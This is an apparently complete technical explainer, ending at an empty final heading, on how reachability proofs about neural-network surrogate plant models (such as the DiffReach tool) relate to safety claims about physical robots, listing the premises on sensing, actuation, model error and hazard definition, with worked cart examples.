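# From a proof about a neural plant model to a safety claim about the physical plant: the premises in between

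## What does a reachability proof about a neural plant model state?

A control system steers a physical process, which engineers call the plant. The plant might be a car, a robot arm or an aircraft. Sensors measure the plant, a controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators such as motors and valves carry out the command. The plant's response appears in the next round of measurements, which makes the arrangement a closed loop.

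The controller may be a formula or a trained neural network. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, note that neural networks increasingly serve as controllers in self-driving vehicles and robots, and that a slight disturbance in a network's input can change its output greatly. Test drives cover only the situations tried. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no run of the system, from any of a stated set of starting points, breaks a stated rule.

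Such a proof must cover the plant as well as the controller, because whether a braking command is safe depends on what the car does next. The verifier (the software that constructs the proof) therefore needs a description of the plant, usually a set of differential equations from physics. These equations are themselves a model, and *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) remarks that the literature typically assumes perfect knowledge of the dynamics.

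Sometimes nobody has usable equations for the plant, as when a robot pushes a block across a table and the motion depends on friction and on where the robot touches the block. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, use a learned model for complex manipulation of this sort. They train a neural network on recorded motion to predict the next state or the state's rate of change, and the verifier works with that network. A network that stands in for the plant is called a surrogate.

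Modelling the plant as a neural network also has a technical attraction. Network verifiers around 2018 handled piecewise-linear constraints, which many networks satisfy and most plants do not, so one could in theory approximate the plant with a network and verify the approximation. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) considered this in *Verisig* but rejected it because it was not clear to them how properties of the approximation would relate to properties of the actual plant. They kept the plant's equations and converted the controller network into differential equations instead. Tools can now bound a network used as either the controller or the plant model, so the remaining obstacle is relating the approximation to the actual plant.

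### Reachable sets and one-sided answers

These proofs use reachability analysis, which *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes as computing the set of states that a system can enter after a bounded amount of time. A state is a list of numbers that describes the plant at an instant, such as positions, angles and speeds. Jafarpour and colleagues write the system as $\dot{x} = f(x, u, w)$, where the rate of change of the state $x$ depends on the command $u$ and a disturbance $w$. The disturbance may vary over time within a set $W$. The reachable set $R(t)$ contains every state the system can be in at time $t$, over all starting states in a set $X_0$ and all disturbances in $W$. The system is safe if $R(t)$ lies inside the safe region at every time.

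Computing $R(t)$ exactly is generally impractical, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set, often a box, that contains all of $R(t)$ and usually some states that the system never enters. If this larger set lies inside the safe region, so does $R(t)$. If it touches the unsafe region, the system may be able to reach an unsafe state, or the over-approximation may be too loose, and the verifier can only report that it found no proof. A verifier is sound if it never reports "safe" for a system that violates the property. A sound verifier may still fail to prove many safe systems safe if its over-approximations are loose.

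A sound verifier's answer is correct for the system it was given. If that system is a surrogate, the answer is correct for the surrogate.

### One verification cycle with two networks

Take a controller network $h$ and a surrogate $\hat{f}$. The verifier goes through the loop one control interval at a time:

1. It starts from a set $X_i$ that contains every state in which the surrogate can be at sampling instant $i$. For $i = 0$ this is the given set of starting states.
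2. It bounds the controller's output over that set, so that for every state in $X_i$ the resulting command lies within the bounds.
3. It holds the command constant until the next sampling instant. Engineers call this a zero-order hold, and it mirrors how digital controllers work.
4. It propagates the states, together with their commands, through the surrogate and obtains a set $X_{i+1}$ that contains every successor.
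5. It compares the new set with the unsafe region. If they overlap, the attempt has failed, at least at this level of precision. Otherwise the verifier returns to the first step with $X_{i+1}$.

The first set contains all the starting states and no later step loses a trajectory, so by induction the sets contain every run of the surrogate up to the last step. But each step also adds states that no run visits, and this excess compounds from step to step.

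Suppose, for example, that a cart approaches a wall and starts between 4 and 5 metres from it. The surrogate predicts that one second at commanded speed $u$ shortens the distance $x$ by $u$ metres. The controller slows the cart as it nears the wall, and a bounding method finds that its command always lies within 0.05 of $0.2x$. A crude verifier turns this into a range of speeds, 0.75 to 1.05 metres per second, and combines every speed with every distance, including the impossible pairing of the farthest start with the slowest command. It gets a distance of 2.95 to 4.25 metres after one second and 2.05 to 3.71 after two. A more careful verifier uses the fact that the command depends on the distance, so the next distance lies within 0.05 of $0.8x$. It gets 3.15 to 4.05 metres, then 2.47 to 3.29. If the cart must stay at least 2.2 metres from the wall for these two seconds, the careful verifier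 can prove that it does, while the crude one cannot prove this for the same cart.

### DiffReach

DiffReach, a tool Shen and Chou presented at Robotics: Science and Systems in Sydney in July 2026, is built to keep such dependencies. It is a good example because it accepts networks as both controller and plant model at once and runs fast enough for a robot to use while planning.

DiffReach represents a set of states as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval:

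$$p(z) \oplus I, \qquad \text{usually with } p(z) = c + Az.$$

Here $z$ lists the state coordinates and time, $c$ is a constant vector, the matrix $A$ records how the quantities vary together, and the interval $I$ is wide enough to contain the polynomial's error. In older tools, the polynomial can grow to many terms. Shen and Chou restrict it to this linear form or a slightly richer one with limited curvature, so every set occupies an array of the same size and a graphics processor can handle many sets in parallel.

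For plant equations in continuous time, the tool divides each control interval into small steps of length $h$ (here a length of time, not the controller). The solution of a differential equation equals its starting value plus the integral of its rate of change. Picard iteration puts a guessed solution into this formula, takes the result as a better guess, and repeats. DiffReach uses it to compute the polynomial, then guesses an interval $I_0$ for the error and runs the iteration once more with the error included. If the resulting error fits inside $I_0$, the enclosure is valid and the tool tries to shrink it. Otherwise, the tool enlarges $I_0$ and tries again. Chaining these enclosures gives a flowpipe, an over-approximation of the states at all times in the control interval, not only at its ends.

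Pushing Taylor models straight through a neural network gives loose results or takes too long. For the networks DiffReach therefore uses CROWN, a bounding method that Jafarpour and colleagues also apply to their controllers. CROWN encloses each neuron's response between two straight lines over the range of inputs that can reach it, and combines these lines, working backwards from the output, into two linear functions of the network's input:

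$$\underline{W}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; f_{NN}(x) \;\le\; \overline{W}x + \overline{b}.$$

Shen and Chou also require the lower and upper functions to have the same slope. Two parallel linear bounds amount to a linear function plus an interval, which is a linear Taylor model, so the output of the network step goes into the dynamics step without conversion. Earlier tools that combined the two techniques typically passed plain intervals between them and lost the dependencies, as the crude verifier did with its cart.

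In continuous mode, the tool bounds the controller network's output with CROWN at each sampling instant. It then appends the command to the state with zero rate of change, to model the zero-order hold, and computes the flowpipe to the next instant. The discrete mode serves the planner and has no controller network. The planner proposes a fixed sequence of actions $u_0, \dots, u_{H-1}$, and the tool propagates the set of states through a one-step surrogate $H$ times. The resulting sets describe the states only at the planning instants.

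The tool is also differentiable, so a training procedure can compute how a small change in a network's weights would change the size of the computed sets. Shen and Chou use this to train surrogates and controllers for both low prediction or tracking error and small reachable sets. They report much tighter sets with only slight losses of accuracy. Training for small sets makes the surrogate easier to verify, but a small reachable set is no evidence that the surrogate resembles the plant. Only the prediction term in the training objective trains the surrogate to match the plant.

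### What the tests measured

Most of the experiments measure how tight the sets are and how quickly the tool computes them. One used a randomly initialised surrogate with three hidden layers of 96 units, over ten steps and 128 starting sets. DiffReach was about 100 times faster there than a version of CROWN that bounds all the steps jointly, but its sets were slightly looser. On the written-out equations of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), the competing tool immrax was slightly faster, but in up to 95 per cent of cases it returned sets of infinite volume, which are sound but prove nothing.

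To judge how loose the certified sets are on larger systems, Shen and Chou compared them with the states reached in 100,000 simulated runs, which give a lower bound on the true set. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, the certified sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled ones in the position coordinates and took about 0.2 seconds to compute. The result was looser for a planar arm with ten joints, where the sampled tip positions spanned 0.48 by 0.63 units and the certified region was 0.84 by 1.23. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the certified region to 0.74 by 0.90.

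The computed sets become looser over longer horizons. On the quadrotor, the median volume of the discrete mode's sets was 1.3 times that of the sampled sets at the basic horizon and 1.9 times at a horizon five times as long. For the continuous mode, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 18.6, excluding the 42 per cent of trajectories that ended in infinite sets. Splitting the starting set along the three attitude angles reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24 per cent.

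The planner picks actions by scoring plans against the reachable sets that follow from them. In one simulated task, it used a cylindrical pusher to move a T-shaped block past a forbidden region, and in the other it flew a quadrotor around a spherical obstacle. With little or no disturbance, planning with reachable sets did about as well as ordinary planning. With larger disturbances it succeeded more often, especially on the quadrotor task. These simulated success rates are useful evidence that the sets help a planner, but a proof needs a different kind of support.

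The hardware test was the pushing task on a Kuka iiwa, an industrial robot arm. The planner ran at about 10 updates a second, or 5 with an extra refinement step. Shen and Chou call the evaluation qualitative, and they don't report how often the real block stayed inside the predicted sets, which is the figure relevant to the physical claim. They also list contact-rich dynamics as a limitation, and pushing a block is a contact task.

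### The sentence that the computation proves

With all this in place it is possible to write down what a successful run in the continuous mode establishes. Let $B$ be the unsafe region, $\delta$ the control interval and $T$ the horizon. Then

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall t \in [0, T]:\quad \hat{x}(t) \notin B,$$

where $\hat{x}$ starts at $x_0$ and obeys $\dot{\hat{x}} = \hat{f}(\hat{x}, u)$, and where the command $u$ equals the controller's output for the state $\hat{x}(i\delta)$ throughout the interval from $i\delta$ to $(i+1)\delta$. In words: from every starting state in $X_0$, at every moment up to $T$, the surrogate under this controller stays out of the unsafe region. Each part of the sentence limits it.

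The starting states form a box around the current state estimate, with a radius $\varepsilon$ that the user chooses. Shen and Chou motivate the box by sensing errors, modelling errors and external disturbances, but their algorithm applies it only at the start and then runs the surrogate with no further disturbance. Jafarpour and colleagues' formulation includes a disturbance $w$ for recurring errors, and DiffReach's does not. A large initial box alone therefore does not make the proof cover a plant that departs slightly from the surrogate at every step. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, deliberately narrow the starting states that each controller must handle. They train several controllers for different starting states because a single controller that they can verify for all of them is very hard to learn in complex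 domains.

The proof covers a finite horizon. Ideally it would cover all $t \ge 0$, which is how Ivanov and colleagues state their verification problem. Shen and Chou's statement covers only times up to $T$. The proofs of Wu and colleagues also have a finite horizon, which their training scheme lengthens in stages. A robot that replans several times a second never reaches the end of any one horizon, so a series of separate statements covers its run, each with a new starting box around a new estimate.

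The property is whatever condition the user checks the sets against, here the avoidance of a region. DiffReach's planner adds a penalty to the objective for any plan whose sets violate this constraint. The optimiser can still select such a plan. The sets are valid over-approximations for whichever plan it selects, but avoidance of the obstacle follows only if that plan's penalty is zero.

In the discrete mode, the proof establishes that for every $x_0$ in the box and every step $k$ up to $H$, the surrogate's state after the actions $u_0, \dots, u_{k-1}$ lies in the computed set. This result treats the planned actions as if they took effect unaltered. On the robot, however, a low-level controller network receives the first few planned actions as references to follow and then issues its own commands.

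The proved sentence is about the surrogate, $\hat{f}$. Shen and Chou say so in their passage on the planner: "Guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics". They add that one could enlarge the reachable sets by a calibrated bound on the model's error, for instance from conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives error bounds from held-out data. They report no such bound for either task. In the abstract, they promise "certified reachable-set over-approximations under bounded uncertainty" without this qualification, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily take the certificate to be about the robot.

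The appendix shows that the pushing and quadrotor surrogates were trained on models of the physical systems, not on the systems themselves. The pushing surrogate was trained on Pymunk, a physics simulator that itself approximates how blocks move on tables. The quadrotor's planning surrogate was trained on the standard equations of motion, but its state includes only three position coordinates, while the equations have twelve variables. It omits speed and tilt, although a real quadrotor's next position depends on both. These gaps are not a flaw in the proof, since its statement about $\hat{f}$ is true whatever $\hat{f}$ was trained on.

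### Two guarantees and the premises between them

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish two kinds of claim about cyber-physical systems, which are computers in a loop with physical processes. An abstract guarantee, $\hat{G}$, is a property of a model $m$ together with its offline artifacts $x$, such as training data and pre-trained networks. A theorem or a reachability computation can settle it without reference to any particular machine. An operational guarantee, $G$, is a falsifiable statement about a real system $w$ in the environment $e$ in which it operates. The plainer terms used here are "model guarantee" for the first and "physical guarantee" for the second.

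What connects them is an assumption, or premise: a statement $A$ about the whole configuration, real system and environment on one side, model and artifacts on the other. Li and colleagues require that it can be true and that it can turn out false. Their example is the premise of no distribution shift, according to which the observations during operation follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. The relation between the three is

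$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G),$$

where $u$ now stands for the configuration $(w, e, m, x)$ and $\models$ means "satisfies". If the model has the property and the premises are true, the real system has the property too.

In the pushing task, $m$ is the surrogate with its controller, and $x$ includes the Pymunk data and the trained weights. The real system $w$ is the Kuka arm with its pusher and the actual block, and $e$ includes the table and its friction. DiffReach can establish the first conjunct of the formula, subject to questions about rounding in its own arithmetic. It does not help establish the second, because the only information about the arm or the table used in the cycle is the state estimate at the start.

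Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee to hold. Read strictly, this is too strong, because the real system may be safe even when a premise fails. For example, a block may stay clear of the forbidden region even though the surrogate predicts its motion badly. The failed premise invalidates the inference, and the real system's safety becomes an open question again. The formula needs the premises to be jointly sufficient, so four true premises do not yield the physical guarantee if the argument also depends on a fifth that nobody wrote down.

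## What must be true for the proof to hold of the physical plant?

A practical way to compile a complete list of premises is to follow the signal around the loop and note each point where the real loop can depart from the computed one. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, identified the assumptions behind two proofs about neural controllers, one for a car that must get up a hill and one for an underwater vehicle that tracks a pipeline. They found three categories: the system starts in one of the stated initial states, the dynamics equations describe it approximately, and a restricted set of observation models relates the measurements to the true state. The assumption about the equations is very broad. It covers the motors, the floor and everything that happens between two samples, and an engineer would test each of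 these differently. A finer division gives nine premises:

1. Starting set: the plant's true state at time zero lies in $X_0$.
2. Environment and disturbances: the surroundings stay within stated conditions, and outside influences stay within stated bounds.
3. Sensing: each state estimate that the controller receives lies within a distance $s$ of the true state.
4. Deployed controller: for the same input, the network on the machine's computer gives an output within $c$ of the output of the network in the proof.
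5. Actuation: the input that reaches the plant lies within $a$ of the command.
6. Model error: for every state and input in the domain of validity (the region over which somebody claims the bound), the plant's next state lies within $m$ of the surrogate's prediction.
7. Behaviour between samples: between two sampling instants, the plant strays no further than a stated distance from its position at the nearer one.
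8. Verifier arithmetic: rounding in the verifier's own calculations never makes a computed set too small.
9. Hazard: every harmful event corresponds to a state in the formal unsafe set $B$.

The letters $m$ and $c$ are plain numbers from here on.

Li and colleagues sorted the assumptions in published papers under 14 tags, which are useful for checking this list. Tags such as "state envelope", "sensing", "actuation feasibility", "timing" and "model validity" match entries directly. The tags for human behaviour and for faults and tampering belong under the environment. People easily forget these assumptions there. For example, a proof about a cart usually depends on nobody pushing it and no wheel coming loose. No tag is specifically about rounding in the verifier or whether the formal unsafe set covers the hazard, although the verifier might, on a loose reading, count as one of the "utility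 components" on which a system relies.

### The start, the surroundings and the hazard

When $X_0$ is a box around the state estimate, as in Shen and Chou's planner, the starting premise is a claim about sensing. The radius of the box must be at least as large as the estimation error at every update.

Variables missing from the state, such as speed in that planner's quadrotor model, are harder to notice. If a surrogate tracks only a cart's position, $X_0$ has no coordinate for velocity, so the starting premise must include a separate condition such as "the cart starts at rest".

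Ruchkin and colleagues use the verifier to find the starting set. They divide the space of initial states and model parameters into boxes, use simulation to discard boxes that are plainly unsafe, and try to verify each of the others. The union of the verified boxes becomes the assumption. This is the largest set that the method can justify at that resolution, though its shape may be awkward to state in an operating manual. Li and colleagues point out that a limited starting set does not invalidate a proof, but later users may mistake the proof for a global one, and two methods that are both described as robust may cover regions that do not overlap.

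Some effects of the environment can be included in the proof as a bounded disturbance. The others are conditions under which the proof's remaining numbers hold. Suppose an engineer measures a cart's model error on a dry, level floor. The error $m$ grows if the wheels slip on a wet floor, and $s$ grows if low sun shines into the camera. The surrogate's predictions stay the same unless moisture and light are among its inputs. The premise must therefore specify the floor, the load, the lighting and any other conditions the measurements depended on. Shen and Chou's certificates allow for uncertainty only at the start, so strictly speaking they do not cover the runs with simulated disturbances, which reached 0.05 in the planning layer for the pushing task and 0.3 in the planning layer for the quadrotor task.

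An unrecorded environmental variable can look like randomness in the data. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2020) assumes that the same state and input always lead to the same next state. If two recordings have the same state and input but different results, perhaps because the floor sloped in one of them, the formula for how quickly the model error varies divides by zero. This error at least makes the problem noticeable, but it would not occur if all the data were recorded on the same slope.

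The hazard premise concerns how "the robot hits something" is translated into a set $B$ of state vectors. For a quadrotor, Knuth and colleagues enclose the whole vehicle in a sphere and check that the sphere, widened by the tracking error, misses every obstacle, which covers every point of the vehicle's body. For a robot arm, the state consists of seven joint angles while the obstacles occupy ordinary space, and they found no equally simple test. Instead, they sample joint configurations near each planned state, work out where the arm would be, and look for collisions. They acknowledge that this is not guaranteed to validate every configuration within the error bound, although no collision occurred when they executed the plans. A proof that the joint angles avoid $B$ would give weaker assurance here than it appears to, because $B$ is known only from samples.

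Other mismatches are more ordinary. The state may give the position of the axle while the bumper extends several centimetres beyond it, or someone may move the obstacle after the survey. If the harm depends on impact speed and the state contains only positions, no choice of $B$ can distinguish a gentle touch from a crash, so the user has to forbid all contact.

### How the errors accumulate

The errors in sensing, computation, actuation and modelling recur at every step. To see how they add up, compare a run of the plant with the surrogate's run from the same starting state. Let $x_k$ be the plant's state and $z_k$ the surrogate's state at sampling instant $k$, and let $d_k = \lVert x_k - z_k \rVert$ be the gap between them. With controller $p$, the surrogate follows

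$$z_{k+1} = \hat{f}(z_k,\, p(z_k)).$$

The plant follows $x_{k+1} = F(x_k, v_k)$, where nobody knows $F$ exactly and $v_k$ is the input that actually reaches the plant.

The derivation uses three Lipschitz constants, each of which limits how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. $L_p$ is the constant for the controller, and $L_x$ and $L_u$ are the constants for the surrogate's response to its state and to its command.

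The controller reads an estimate within $s$ of $x_k$, and hence within $d_k + s$ of $z_k$. Its exact output therefore differs from $p(z_k)$ by at most $L_p(d_k + s)$. Rounding adds at most $c$ and the actuators at most $a$:

$$\lVert v_k - p(z_k) \rVert \;\le\; L_p(d_k + s) + c + a.$$

Now feed the plant's state and input into the surrogate. Its prediction differs from $z_{k+1}$ by at most $L_x d_k$ because of the different state, plus $L_u$ times the difference in input. The plant's actual next state lies within $m$ of that prediction. Adding these up gives

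$$d_{k+1} \;\le\; (L_x + L_u L_p)\, d_k \;+\; m + L_u\,(L_p s + c + a).$$

Call the factor in front of $d_k$ the growth factor $g$ and everything after it the per-step error $b$. Repeating the inequality gives

$$d_k \;\le\; g^k d_0 + b\,\frac{g^k - 1}{g - 1} \qquad (g \neq 1).$$

If $g$ is above 1, old errors grow and the bound rises exponentially. If $g$ is below 1, old errors fade and the bound levels off at $b/(1-g)$.

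The physical claim follows if the surrogate's reachable set at each step, widened by $d_k$ in every direction, does not overlap $B$. The starting premise makes $d_0$ zero, because the proof covers a surrogate run from every state in $X_0$. The allowance for movement between samples widens the set further. Correct verifier arithmetic ensures that the set was large enough before widening. The environmental premise keeps $m$, $s$, $c$ and $a$ valid, and the hazard premise makes the comparison with $B$ meaningful.

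These quantities need different kinds of evidence. The Lipschitz constants belong to two known networks, so in principle a computer can bound them without access to the plant. Knuth and colleagues report that one method for tight bounds did not scale to their networks, and they estimated the constants from samples. The value of $c$ depends on the computer that runs the controller. But $m$, $s$ and $a$ are facts about the world, which more computation on the surrogate cannot establish. They require measurements, reference instruments or a trusted physical model.

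A related recursion appears in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which bounds a model's prediction error after $n$ steps in terms of its one-step error and a Lipschitz constant. That bound measures error as a distance between probability distributions and assumes a fixed sequence of actions. With a controller in the loop, an error in the state also changes the next command, which is why $L_p$ appears here.

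It is also possible to put the errors into the verifier's calculation from the start. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, take a network $N$ whose output lies within $\epsilon$ of the dynamics throughout a region $\mathcal{X}$ and replace the original system by

$$x_{k+1} = N(x_k) + d, \qquad \lVert d \rVert \le \epsilon, \quad x_k \in \mathcal{X},$$

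where $d$ is a disturbance that may change at every step. Every run of the original system within $\mathcal{X}$ is then also a run of this one, so a sound proof that covers all such disturbances carries over. A verifier that keeps track of dependencies will often give a tighter answer this way than the recursion does. The same idea can serve a machine in operation: *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a scheme that simulates a candidate action followed by a learned safety policy, surrounds the simulated path with a tube for the remaining model error, and certifies the action only if the tube stays clear of the failure set.

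### Staying where the error bound applies

The bound $m$ holds over a domain of validity $D$, a set of pairs of states and applied inputs. The recursion uses the bound at the plant's own pair $(x_k, v_k)$, which may differ from the surrogate's. At each step, therefore, $D$ must contain the widened set of states paired with the correspondingly widened set of inputs, not just the surrogate's run.

This argument looks circular because the plant stays in $D$ if the gap is small, but the bound on the gap assumes that the plant is in $D$. According to *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021), the model error a system encounters depends on the states it visits, and a poor tracking controller lets it visit more states and so encounter larger errors.

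Induction removes the circularity. At step 0 the gap is zero. Suppose that at step $k$ the gap is at most the computed value. Then $(x_k, v_k)$ lies in the widened sets, and the verifier has already checked that these fit inside $D$. So $m$ applies to this step, and the recursion gives the bound for step $k+1$. If the check fails at some step, the argument gives no bound on how far the plant may depart from the surrogate after that step.

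The argument is slightly different in continuous time, when $m$ bounds an error in the rate of change. Suppose the plant left $D$, and consider the first moment at which it reached the boundary. The error bound applied up to that moment, so the plant was still inside the tube. If the tube lies strictly within $D$, the plant cannot have been on the boundary, so it never left $D$.

Knuth and colleagues build the check into a planner. They bound the model error by $\epsilon$ and shrink the trusted domain by $\epsilon$ on every side. If the surrogate's next planned point lies in the shrunken domain, the real system's next point lies in the full one. At each step they also choose a command that, according to the surrogate, would return the system to the plan immediately. This cancels the previous deviation and leaves only the new model error, so the deviation never exceeds $\epsilon$. They prove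 this by induction too. The method requires the system to have at least as many inputs as state variables, which rules out most vehicles.

Their simulations show what happens when the premise fails. In a two-dimensional test system, the largest deviation with feedback over 70 pairs of start and goal was 0.199, within the bound of 0.215. When they executed such plans without feedback, the system left the trusted domain and diverged, even though every plan stayed inside it, and the maximum deviation averaged 12.8. With a planner that ignored the domain, the average was 8.7 even with feedback. On a simulated quadrotor, feedback made such plans worse (10.6 against 4.3 without it), because the corrections came from a model that was wrong in the regions the plans entered. Chou and colleagues add that a planner "can and will exploit errors in the learned dynamics". Optimisation tends to favour trajectories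 that look better than they are because of the surrogate's errors, so an average error over randomly chosen states is a poor guide to the error along an optimised plan.

A single $m$ for the whole domain can be wasteful, because a learned model is usually more accurate near its training data. Chou and colleagues let the bound vary from place to place. The error at the visited point is then at most the bound at the planned point plus a term that grows with the distance between them. In the notation used here, if $L_m$ limits how fast the model error changes, the growth factor rises by

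$$L_m (1 + L_p).$$

The gap stays bounded only if the controller pulls the runs together faster than this added term drives them apart. The ordinary distance between the runs may grow for a while before it shrinks, so the analysis searches for a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance in which the runs approach each other. It treats the model error as the only disturbance, which means setting $s$, $c$ and $a$ to zero in the recursion.

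### A cart in front of a wall

Suppose a cart has to hold its position at a mark on the floor. A wall stands 0.15 m beyond the mark on the near side, and the cart starts between 0 and 0.1 m from the mark on the far side. Let $z$ be the position relative to the mark, positive away from the wall, so that the wall is at $-0.15$. The surrogate and controller are

$$\hat{f}(z,u) = z + 0.1\,u, \qquad p(z) = -0.5\,z,$$

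with a step of 0.1 seconds and a horizon of 20 steps. The command $u$ is a speed in metres per second. In closed loop the surrogate obeys $z_{k+1} = 0.95\,z_k$. It approaches the mark from the far side and never crosses it, so a proof about the surrogate alone leaves the full 0.15 m to spare.

For the real cart, let the model error be $m = 0.002$ m per step, the sensor error $s = 0.02$ m and the actuation error $a = 0.05$ m/s, and take the rounding error $c$ as zero. The constants are $L_x = 1$, $L_u = 0.1$ and $L_p = 0.5$. The per-step error is

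$$b = 0.002 + 0.1\,(0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.05) = 0.008 \text{ m},$$

and the growth factor is $1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1.05$. After 20 steps the bound on the gap is

$$0.008 \times \frac{1.05^{20} - 1}{0.05} = 0.265 \text{ m}.$$

This is more than the available 0.15 m, so there is no proof. The bound passes 0.15 m at step 14.

The calculation is sound but throws information away. Lipschitz constants record the size of a response and not its direction. If the cart is too close to the wall, the controller drives it back, so the effect of the command should be subtracted from the gap, whereas the crude factor adds it. One can avoid this by bounding the closed-loop map $z \mapsto \hat{f}(z, p(z))$ as a whole, which here has the factor $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$. The per-step error is the same, and the bound becomes

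$$0.008 \times \frac{1 - 0.95^{20}}{0.05} = 0.103 \text{ m}.$$

Broken down by source, with rounded figures, the two bounds are:

| Source of error | Added per step | After 20 steps, factor 1.05 | After 20 steps, factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 0.002 m | 0.066 m | 0.026 m |
| Sensing | 0.001 m | 0.033 m | 0.013 m |
| Actuation | 0.005 m | 0.165 m | 0.064 m |
| Total | 0.008 m | 0.265 m | 0.103 m |

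These bounds apply at the sampling instants. Any other moment is within 0.05 seconds of one, so if the cart always stays below 0.2 m/s, it moves at most another 0.01 m. The total is then 0.113 m, and the claim holds with a little under 4 cm to spare. The applied speed never exceeds 0.13 m/s in this example, but the cart's actual speed staying below 0.2 m/s is a separate premise about the cart. The 4 cm must also cover any mistake about the hazard. If $z$ describes the axle and the bumper sticks out 5 cm towards the wall, the claim fails even though every other premise is true.

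The claim also needs the model-error bound $m$ to hold for positions from about $-0.10$ to $0.14$ m and applied speeds of up to 0.13 m/s. The surrogate only visits positions from 0 to 0.1 m. If an engineer measured the model error only there, the induction would stop after a single step, because the real cart may then be at $-0.008$ m, outside that range.

If the sensor error is 0.10 m, the per-step error rises to 0.012 m and the bound after 20 steps rises to 0.154 m, which is past the wall even before the allowance for movement between samples. The claim is then false, because a cart that starts at the mark will reach $-0.154$ m if its sensor constantly reads 0.10 m too far from the wall and the other errors also push it towards the wall at their limits. With the allowance included, the claim holds for sensor errors of up to about 0.078 m.

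Violating the starting premise does less damage in this case. If the cart starts 0.03 m on the wrong side of the mark, the initial gap of 0.03 m shrinks to 0.011 m by step 20, and the claim still holds. With a growth factor of 1.05, the same gap would have grown to 0.08 m. As the horizon grows, the bound with factor 0.95 approaches 0.16 m, so these numbers cannot support a claim that the cart stays off the wall indefinitely.

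### What the training log records

The boundary between the premises for sensing, actuation and model error depends on where the engineers recorded the training data, so the premises are not independent. Each entry in a training log contains a state, an input and the next state. The input may be the command the controller issued or the input the plant received, such as a measured wheel speed. The states may come from the robot's own estimator or from a more accurate reference such as a motion-capture system.

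If the log contains applied inputs, the surrogate represents the plant alone, and the actuation error needs its own term. If it contains commands, the surrogate represents the actuators and the plant together. The difference between command and applied input is then part of the model error, and $a$ drops out of the recursion. For the cart, the model error could then be as large as $0.002 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.007$ m, which leaves the total unchanged at 0.008 m. The model error may be smaller in practice, because the surrogate can learn a regular fault such as a motor that always runs 5 per cent slow. A motor that is slow to respond is harder to model, because the next state then depends on earlier commands, and a surrogate that receives only the current command cannot predict it well.

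Mixing the two conventions makes the bound too small or too large. An engineer who takes $m = 0.002$ m from a log of applied inputs, then leaves out $a$ believing that the surrogate includes the motors, gets a gap of 0.038 m when the correct bound is 0.103 m. An engineer who makes the opposite mistake measures 0.007 m against commands and still adds $a$, which gives 0.167 m and loses a valid proof.

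If the recorded states are estimates, the surrogate predicts the next estimate from the current one, and the proof is about estimates. The controller acts on the same estimates, so $s$ no longer enters through the controller. But whether the plant hits the wall depends on its true position, so the unsafe set must grow by $s$.

The effect of sensor error on the logged data depends on the kind of error. A constant offset shifts both states in each entry equally. This cart's predicted movement depends only on the command, so the offset cancels, and only a reference instrument would reveal it, however much of this data was collected. If the error instead jumps between $+0.02$ and $-0.02$ m from one reading to the next, the recorded movement can be wrong by 0.04 m. The apparent model error could then reach 0.042 m per step, 21 times the real error, and the proof would fail because of noise in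 the log.

A surrogate trained on simulator data, as in Shen and Chou's pushing task, captures only the effects that the simulator models. If the simulator has ideal motors and reports exact states, $s$ and $a$ remain as separate terms, and $m$ must also include the difference between the simulator and the plant.

### Premises that hold only with some probability

Often an engineer can say only that a premise holds with a stated probability. If five premises each fail in at most 1 per cent of runs, the chance that at least one fails is at most 5 per cent:

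$$P(\text{at least one fails}) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\text{premise } i \text{ fails}) \;=\; 5 \times 0.01.$$

This is the union bound, which does not require the failures to be independent. The chance that at least one premise fails is 5 per cent if no two ever fail in the same run, 4.9 per cent if they fail independently, and 1 per cent if they always fail together. In at least 95 per cent of runs, all five premises hold and the physical guarantee follows.

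Knuth and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities. Their guarantee depends on three estimated Lipschitz constants, each large enough with probability $\rho$, and they give the overall probability as $\rho^3$ on the grounds that the samples are independent. At their value of $\rho = 0.975$, the product is 0.927. The union bound, which does not require independence, gives 0.925, so the assumption gains almost nothing here and is hardly worth defending.

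Ruchkin and colleagues also multiply the probabilities of their assumptions, and they write that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless they share a cause of violation. For premises that must all hold, this seems backwards, because a shared cause makes failures coincide, and the chance that every premise holds is then higher than the product. The warning does apply to redundancy, which they also discuss, where a system needs only one of two sensors to work. If each sensor fails 1 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 per cent. If all the failures come from fog that blinds both sensors at once, the chance is 1 per cent.

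Shared causes can also make the individual figures in the union bound wrong. A wet floor, for example, can increase both the model error and the actuation error. If the 1 per cent figures come from dry floors, their sum is not a valid bound for wet floors.

It also has to be clear what each percentage is a percentage of. Knuth and colleagues' probability refers to the samples from which they estimated the constants. If the estimates are large enough, the guarantee holds for all time, and if they are too small, it may fail on run after run. A sensor might give a bad reading in 1 per cent of runs, or at 1 per cent of time steps. In the second case, the union bound over the cart's 20 steps only limits the chance of a bad reading during a run to 20 per cent. With five such premises, the bound on their combined chance of failure reaches 100 per cent, so the guarantee is empty.

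## How can the learned model be tied to the plant?

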